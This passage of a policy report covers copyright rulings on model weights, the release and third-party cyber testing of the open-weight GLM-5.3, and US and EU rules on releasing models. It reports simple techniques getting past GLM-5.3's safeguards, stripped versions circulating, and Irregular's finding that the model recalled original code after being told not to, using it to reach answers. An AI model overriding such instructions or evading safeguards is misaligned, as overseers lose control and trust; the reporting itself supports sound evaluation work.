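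The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that the court barred Suno from storing the songs in its models and from offering the model trained on them in Germany, even though Suno had trained it in the United States. That ruling is also open to appeal.

### What the rulings mean for someone who distributes weights

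The table compares the two courts' positions. The row on downloads is inferred from their reasoning, because the Munich cases were about hosted services.

| | Munich | London |
|---|---|---|
| Can the weights contain a copy? | Yes, if the model has memorised the work | No, on the facts of the Getty case |
| Publishing weights for download | Would copy any memorised work | Does not infringe through the weights alone |
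| Hosting the model | Infringes if the server is in Germany, and so does offering the model there | Does not infringe through the weights alone |
| Copied output | The provider is responsible | Not decided |

Under the Munich approach, a developer that published a code model with a memorised function could face claims from the function's author, and so could a site that stored the weights. A company that downloaded them might also be liable. Lemley and Cooper explain that if American courts took the same view, downloading the weights to a company's server would be an infringement unless it was fair use, even if the model never output the memorised function. The developer's licence wouldn't help, because a developer such as Z.ai or DeepSeek can't license code that belongs to somebody else.

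A host that lost a copyright case over its training code could withdraw the model and retrain it without the disputed work, but a publisher of open weights couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

If the London ruling stands, developers can distribute weights in Britain with much less worry, even if the models were trained abroad. If Getty wins, the difference between offering a model for download and hosting it could matter a great deal. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, points out that Stability AI brought the weights into Britain only for the downloadable version. The web version ran on foreign servers, so it would presumably be lawful. A foreign developer could then avoid liability by keeping its weights outside Britain.

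The two rulings may conflict less than they seem to, because they applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA showed that the model reproduced the lyrics when asked for them, while Getty had dropped its claims about outputs before the London judgment. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented AI developers in several of the American cases.) Under that test, the same model could contain a copy of a famous song but not of an obscure one.

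For code, the answer might depend on what counts as straightforward. GEMA needed only a song's title, while the StarCoder2 researchers prompted the model with 100 tokens of the original, which they could do only because they already had the file. A court might well find that this isn't easy extraction. But programming assistants routinely receive long pieces of code as prompts, so a 100-token prompt is normal for a code model. Famous functions that a model can write from their names alone are a clearer risk.

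The European Union's highest court may settle part of the copyright question in a case that a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles. The court does not have to follow that advice.

### Does the law reward secrecy?

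Disclosing training data can expose a developer to lawsuits. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its sources. In July, the writer Richard Kadrey and others sued Meta and used that disclosure as evidence. In its Llama 2 paper, published the same month, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources.

Supporters of open models argue that if lawsuits mainly reach developers that disclose their training data, others will learn to disclose less, and researchers will lose the information they need to study memorisation. BigCode let every programmer check whether The Stack contained their work, while a developer that took everything on GitHub without disclosing it might never hear from most of the programmers whose code it used.

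Keeping training data secret protects a developer less than it appears to. GEMA proved its case from ChatGPT's answers, and the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* found examples of their own code in Copilot's suggestions. LG München I also notes that researchers can tell whether an output is memorised without seeing the training data, for instance from how confidently the model predicts it. Once a case is under way, a court can order a developer to reveal what it used. A developer that chose its data carefully may also benefit from being able to prove it. Governments can reduce the advantage of secrecy by requiring every developer to describe its data, and the EU now requires a summary.

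The reply is convincing for famous works, whose owners have lawyers and know what to ask for, but much weaker for ordinary code. Someone who wrote a small library would first have to suspect a particular model and then test it with the right prompts, and a host's filter might hide the match. Looking up a name in The Stack, by contrast, takes a minute. For now, developers probably do benefit from not disclosing their training data.

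Hiding the training data helps a developer less if it also publishes the weights, as Z.ai does with GLM-5.3. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model without a filter, give it the first half of one of their own files, and calculate how likely it is to write the rest. A developer worried about what its model has memorised therefore has a reason to keep the weights private too.

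## GLM-5.3, a test of publishing a model skilled at building exploits

In August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, two weeks after warning that the model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Until then, people debating whether to publish such models had to rely mostly on predictions. By the end of October, at least five outside groups had reported tests of GLM-5.3.

### The announcement

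Z.ai announced the model on Friday 14 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company rewarded the model in training for finding security flaws, but did not intend its skill at exploiting them to grow so much.

The table shows scores from Z.ai's own documentation, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and trigger them. ExploitGym, like ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build exploits.

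| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 869 tasks, up to six hours each | 4.5% | 15.0% | 28.4% | 33.7% |

Some press reports attribute the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, which has the same base model as Fable 5.

GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym by about ten tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, so it was effectively tied with the two American models at finding flaws. It was clearly behind them at exploiting flaws, though it solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. Developers have an obvious reason to overstate their own models' abilities, but Z.ai's ExploitBench score for Kimi K3, 32.2%, is almost the same as the 32% that UK AISI and CAISI reported in July, so Z.ai either ran the test fairly or reused that result.

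Z.ai also worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin to test the model on real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. It describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as medium to high risk, while Axios reports that Z.ai rated over 1,000 as high or critical.

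On the same day, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code repositories for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Maintainers who used it straight away had two weeks to fix the flaws it found before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### Two weeks of restricted access

During the delay, Z.ai gave only selected partners and verified users access to the most sensitive security functions, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

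Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is included in the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model.

The delay would still have let Z.ai postpone or cancel the release if the partners had found something alarming. But two weeks is very little time to repair software compared with the 90 days maintainers normally get.

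Z.ai also weakened its precaution by publishing the 320 billion weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while still holding back the full model. Many programmers had already tried Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an article written by AI agents, reports that Anthropic later had Flash build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. If that is right, a model with much of the full model's dangerous skill was already public during the safety tests.

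The full weights followed on 28 August, under the custom licence that requires the largest hosting companies to pass a security review.

### GPT-2's slower release in 2019

OpenAI had taken a much slower approach, known as a staged release, with GPT-2, a general language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version with 124 million weights in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

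OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over 264 days, while GLM-5.3's full weights came out 14 days after its announcement. OpenAI could see what people did with each version before publishing a larger one. It also gave early access to the larger versions to some outside researchers, who studied how convincing readers found GPT-2's text and whether extremists could adapt the model. When OpenAI published the last version, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

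But OpenAI did not fully control the timing. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size as the largest GPT-2. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Z.ai's process was closer to a short period of vetted access followed by full publication. Flash could have served as a first stage, but Z.ai left only days between the two releases, which is hardly enough time to discover misuse. A staged release also works only if the smaller version's abilities give some indication of the larger one's, so a skill that appears suddenly at the last stage would still surprise the developer.

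### The American government's test and Anthropic's

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released. CAISI and its British counterpart had tested Kimi K3 before that model's weights were public, when the developer could still have acted on the results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

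Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their own test on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The standard error of that 1.5-point difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so two equally good models could easily differ by that much through luck.

GLM-5.3 seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Their ExploitBench scores are also close, at 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's test and 57.2% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag seems shorter than the six to seven months on Epoch AI's wider index of hacking tests.

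Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The result matters most for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, because those with their own copy can remove the safeguards. According to Le Fil IA, altered versions without the safeguards were circulating by the end of September.

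Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. But the paper also acknowledges that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. It reports that GLM-5.3, which is free, is nearly as good at building exploits as a model Anthropic had limited to selected customers, a result that a company would not obviously want to publicize about a competitor.

### Epoch AI's test on Firefox and Chrome

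Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code, including security fixes, a few days before it ships them to users. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to attack the current version of the browser.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, the model produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

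Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early experiments and a realistic offline environment. A criminal group would have to do some of the same preparation, but it could then attack each new version for about $1,000 or sell its setup to others.

Firefox now ships an update every week. An attacker who needed the full 48 hours would still have about five days to use an exploit before the next version arrived, and longer against people who delay updating.

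The six successes are not entirely separate evidence, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October in Firefox 159, so later attacks should be harder. The model will not always have such a flaw available. The test also covered only one browser, and Epoch AI makes no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

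Epoch AI spent around $100,000 trying to compromise Chrome with GLM-5.3 and failed. Its researchers warn that a better setup or a stronger model might succeed. Anthropic reportedly got a $20.40 attack from Flash, but that doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's result. A test may supply a known flaw in one part of Chrome, as ExploitBench does, while Epoch AI was looking for an attack on the complete, current browser.

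No hosting company's safeguards, including Z.ai's, interrupted Epoch AI's work. Z.ai could watch what users did on its own servers, and it had said in August that it was screening requests and monitoring use, but neither measure stopped a long and expensive effort to build browser exploits. Epoch AI's purpose was legitimate, and a service that blocked all such work would be useless to many security researchers.

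### Irregular's test, and answers from memory

The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. The model had to choose a way through a network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the thirteen at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

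"At least once" leaves open how reliable the model was, and failed attempts on a real network may give an attacker away.

Irregular also hid flaws in copies of open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. A model that can recall the original code can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, which is much easier than finding one in unfamiliar code. In some runs the recalled code provided an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found.

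This is a reason to be careful with CyberGym scores too. Z.ai removed the version history from its test machines and blocked most of the internet to prevent cheating, but neither measure removes what the model learned in training. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory may raise all models' scores without changing the ranking much. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 flaws, and memory alone can't easily explain any that nobody had found before.

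GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had explicitly told it not to, and it used that code to get the right answer. This is a concern for companies that let the model work unsupervised on their own systems, even for purely defensive purposes. Irregular advises testing how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

### Who the testers are

Epoch AI and Irregular do not sell rival models, although Irregular has done testing for OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published its own evaluation on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

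Z.ai, its American competitor and two governments all describe a large improvement in building exploits, so bias among the testers is unlikely to explain the main finding. Their interests are more likely to affect their predictions of how much harm the release will do.

### Marginal risk

A model that can build exploits does not necessarily make the world much more dangerous, because attackers may already have something just as good. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess marginal risk. An analyst has to:

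1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences already work against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied this to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research too weak to show how much risk open models added. Many studies showed that a model could help with something harmful without checking what a person could do with only a search engine.

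Suppose a criminal group with some technical skill and a few thousand dollars wants to attack people who have not yet installed the latest fixes. In early August, this group could have downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never completed a full exploit in the joint government test, while GLM-5.3 built 50 in Anthropic's test. The tasks may have differed, but the gap looks large enough to matter.

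The group could also have tried a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is considerably better than GLM-5.3. If criminals could easily get past the safeguards on closed models, publishing GLM-5.3 would add little risk. So the added risk depends partly on Anthropic's finding that Claude's safeguards held, which comes from Anthropic's test of its own product. A government hacking unit whose staff could already write exploits probably gained much less from the release.

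If Saxe is right that GLM-5.2 was already a security emergency, much of the risk came with that model in June, and GLM-5.3 added less than one might infer from its exploit scores.

Existing defences still offer some protection. Chrome withstood Epoch AI's attempts, and a browser exploit works only if somebody visits the attacker's page. Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move fixes from test versions to ordinary users sooner, and avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. A browser maker could make these changes fairly easily, but they don't help an organisation that takes months to install updates.

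On this evidence, the release probably added to what moderately skilled attackers could do, but it is less clear how long that effect lasted. Epoch AI expected the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and thought that model might be even better at this kind of work. If a model as good as GLM-5.3 was going to appear about ten weeks later anyway, Z.ai's decision mostly brought the risk forward by that much. But every developer can make that argument about the next one, and Moonshot might have been more cautious if Z.ai had held back.

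The same comparison applies to defenders. In August, a small security firm was not part of Glasswing, and the closed models it could buy often refused to write exploits, even for testing. GLM-5.3 was also far better than anything the firm could use before. The framework covers added risk, so anyone deciding whether to publish has to estimate the added benefits separately.

### The argument over the release

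Within three days of the announcement, on 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page in a post warning that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic made a similar case in September, when Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. Both companies sell closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Brockman's warning came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

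Z.ai argued that attackers should not be the only ones to benefit from openness. If everyone can see open-source code, it wrote, the world also needs "an open shield". The best example so far of a defender needing an open model is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate that same break-in.

A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". It says governments should secure their own systems and those of companies, to prepare for a world in which everyone can run something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Better defences are worth having whether or not the weights spread. But delaying that spread is still useful even if it can't be prevented forever, because governments would need years to carry out the commentary's advice.

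On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert thought there would have been more attacks, but that the increase would have looked like existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden jump. As evidence, Lambert cited GLM-5.3, which seemed to have reached the level that people had feared in April. More than a month after its release, there was "little public evidence that much has changed".

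Lambert is right to treat the warnings as predictions that can turn out wrong. Too much of the debate about open weights had consisted of claims that nobody could check. But the calm after GLM-5.3 is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. By late August, Glasswing's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws for about five months. In April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had yet examined with such a model. If little happened in September, it may be partly because Anthropic withheld the weights in the spring.

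Thirty-nine days is also a short test. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and victims often take months to notice a break-in.

### The October disclosures

Later that month, companies and security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP's developers shipped fixes on 21 October, after security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to find the flaws.

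Word of PHP2Shell leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, because many people feared that attackers with AI would act before website owners could install the fixes. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

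In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by the original argument but was "nervous about it". Lambert expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software, and thought "fine" had been a poor word for it. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had warned of a new period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

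Some of the earlier warnings look exaggerated so far. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. Anthropic predicted in the same month that the fallout from such abilities spreading could be severe, but that prediction was so vague that almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

Lambert thought Epoch AI's Firefox result showed how many things have to go right for an attacker, who must still get people to visit the page containing the exploit. That is a fair point about any single exploit, but it is less reassuring when a group can produce a new one every week.

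October's disclosures are weak evidence against publishing weights. Defenders using closed models found the PHP flaws, and would presumably have found them if Z.ai had never released anything. A rise in disclosures may even be good news, because reported flaws can be fixed, but it also strains the people fixing them. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were struggling to keep up, but thinks this "seems like the system working".

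GLM-5.3 matters more after a fix comes out, because an attacker could use a downloaded model to work backwards from the fix, roughly as Epoch AI did with Firefox. No mass attacks followed for at least five days after the PHP fixes, even though such a model was freely available, which is a small piece of evidence for Lambert's side.

### Why it is hard to trace an attack to GLM-5.3

The tests by Anthropic, Epoch AI and Irregular were controlled experiments with no real victims. Lambert mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, but does not tie it to GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That report appeared on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, two weeks before anyone could download the full model, so publishing those weights can't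 have led to the attack.

Criminals may still have used the model. An investigator usually finds the attacker's commands and perhaps the exploit, but neither necessarily shows which model wrote it. If the attacker ran GLM-5.3 on rented GPUs, no AI company has a record of the requests, so nobody can count malicious users as Anthropic did on its own service.

Suppose criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 20 attacks, and each attack had a 5% chance of being publicly traced to the model. The chance that none would be traced is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A lack of publicly traced attacks would therefore make a large number of attacks somewhat less likely, but could not rule it out.

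The difficulty of tracing attacks also doesn't show that there are many hidden ones. An unexplained break-in isn't necessarily evidence that open weights cause harm, since attackers also use closed models, older tools and their own skill.

The absence of a visible catastrophe is better evidence, because if someone had used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals or power stations across a country, people would know about the damage even if they never learned which model was involved. For smaller attacks, researchers could measure how soon attackers begin to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public, and whether that interval shrank after 28 August. This would not separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of other models that improved over the same months, but it would show whether defenders have less time to install fixes.

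## Government rules on releasing models

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. In 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict publication. The NTIA answered in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to act if the risks grew.

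The Biden administration wrote one rule about weights, in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect. The United States therefore had no general rule on who could release a powerful model or how when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

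### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, printed as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
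2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else on a list of trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

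The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Under the order's terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence to develop, publish or distribute a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a very similar requirement under a different law.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

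On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

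The two sides disagree about why this was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that it could make a cyber weapon work. Press reports named the partner as Amazon. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

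Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow trick, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the trick turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without it. If Anthropic is right, the government was objecting to something programmers ask code models to do every day. But neither side published the demonstration, so outsiders can't tell whether it was as harmless as Anthropic said.

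Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. The Pentagon had been trying since earlier in the year to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was fighting this in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities.

### Was access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which Rozenshtein says no government had used before to control access to an AI model. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. This kind of letter requires one company to get a licence for a particular kind of export, and it takes effect at once, without public consultation.

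Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that a person who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export.

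American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country, even within the United States. A model's weights would fit this rule best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees, including some of the researchers Anthropic would need to fix a flaw.

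To reach customers, the Commerce Department had to argue that using the model was enough for export rules to apply. One possible argument is that someone who collects enough of the model's answers can copy some of its abilities, a technique called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* doubts this argument would work. Export rules treat human-readable source code as something a company can "release" to a foreigner but exclude the finished program, even though a skilled person can work backwards from the program to the code. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it wasn't covered yet.

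Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. That might justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weaker reason to block a whole model that mostly helps people write ordinary software, unless its filters have failed.

The same body of law exempts software that is already widely available. So the government's claim was weakest for a hosted model, where it could still switch off access, and a published model may fall outside the rules altogether. Nobody has tested whether a letter like Anthropic's could stop an American developer from publishing a model.

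### How the shutdown ended

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government, arguing that it lacked legal authority for the order. The dispute ended before a court ruled on this. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", and three days later the department lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

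In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

A developer that had published Fable's weights could hardly have promised to report malicious activity.

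### Reports of officials choosing the users

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general launch.

Later that month, CNBC reported that officials were taking over decisions about who could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of that report, cites two people familiar with the matter. One of them said companies would need explicit approval for each partner, which would have left little purpose for Anthropic's Glasswing or OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House denied giving approvals and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That week it launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle.

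The anonymous claims may have been exaggerated, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both still taking applications for vetted access in the autumn. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight, and could have felt that it needed approval even without a written rule requiring it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank usually aligned with the Democrats, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to secret rules because they would let a president favour one company over another. It calls for Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic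 had asked for a similar power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

### The August framework and its exemption

The administration described the finished scheme to AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability are asked to submit those models for testing before release. American open-weight models are exempt regardless of their capabilities.

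People familiar with the scheme expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. They also thought companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their abilities increased sharply.

The White House did not publish the framework, so it is hard to be more exact. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it. A small developer that hasn't seen the framework can't easily tell whether it is exempt.

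### Measures against Chinese models

The exemption covers American models, but in 2026 most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese. American officials have considered several ways to discourage their use. The table draws on ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report from July, and on later accounts.

| Measure | Intended effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
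| Entity List, a trade blacklist | Suppliers need a licence to send the company American goods or technology | Approved by an official panel for DeepSeek and over 100 other firms, but on hold in June; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Limits on government purchases | Keep Chinese models out of official work | In use |
| Security warnings | Put businesses off | Three agencies published a warning about distillation in September |
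| Liability for American hosts | Make hosts guarantee the models' security and pay if someone compromises them | Considered, not adopted by July |
| Supply-chain rules aimed at open models | Restrict their use in the United States | Drafted, then dropped |
| Limits on renting advanced American chips remotely | Slow the training of new Chinese models | Adopted in November |

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the administration delayed the blacklisting to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that Washington was relying instead on purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors.

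The Entity List restricts what people may supply to a company, so a listing alone would not forbid an American programmer to download a file that DeepSeek had already published. This effect is narrower than the one ChinaTechNews describes, which is that a listing would block American access to the companies' technology. Many firms would probably still stop using the model to avoid a legal dispute.

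If the United States went further and banned GLM-5.3 outright, Hugging Face would have to take the files down and American hosts would have to stop offering the model. Anyone who already had a copy could still run it. The compressed version is 465 GB, so it fits on one ordinary hard drive, and someone with a gigabit connection can send it to another country in about an hour. A Chinese website wouldn't have to obey the ban, and a criminal group in a third country would hardly be affected. The ban would mainly take the model away from law-abiding American companies, some of which use it for defence.

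*The Wrong Lever*, an article in the newsletter adakonig, argues that orders like the one in June may push people towards models that no government can switch off. That seems likely for some foreign companies, which learned then that they could lose a tool without warning.

Limits on chips, by contrast, take effect before there is a model file to copy. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* describes the November rules, which restrict remote use of advanced American chips and servers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these rules, together with stronger defences against distillation, were delaying GLM-5.5 and other flagship models. A few weeks is too short to know how long the delay will be, and models also run late for other reasons. Graylin and Rosenwasser argued in Lawfare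 in July that export controls can't stop the spread of leading models, but slowing it could still give defenders time.

### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act doesn't require permission to publish a model. It gives duties to anyone who puts a "general-purpose" model on the European market, wherever they are based, and it counts uploading the weights to a public site as doing so. The ordinary duties are to:

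- write technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

A free and open-source model is exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, change and share it. A developer outside Europe that qualifies also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. Developers that qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, so they can't keep that data entirely secret.

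The European Commission explained in its July 2025 guidelines which licences qualify for the European exemption. A developer may ask for credit, and may be able to include narrow restrictions for safety. It can't charge for the model, limit it to research or non-commercial use, or make large users get a separate licence. DeepSeek V4 Pro's MIT licence should therefore qualify. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax M3 probably don't, because all three require some companies to ask for permission once their revenue passes a threshold.

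### Two compute thresholds

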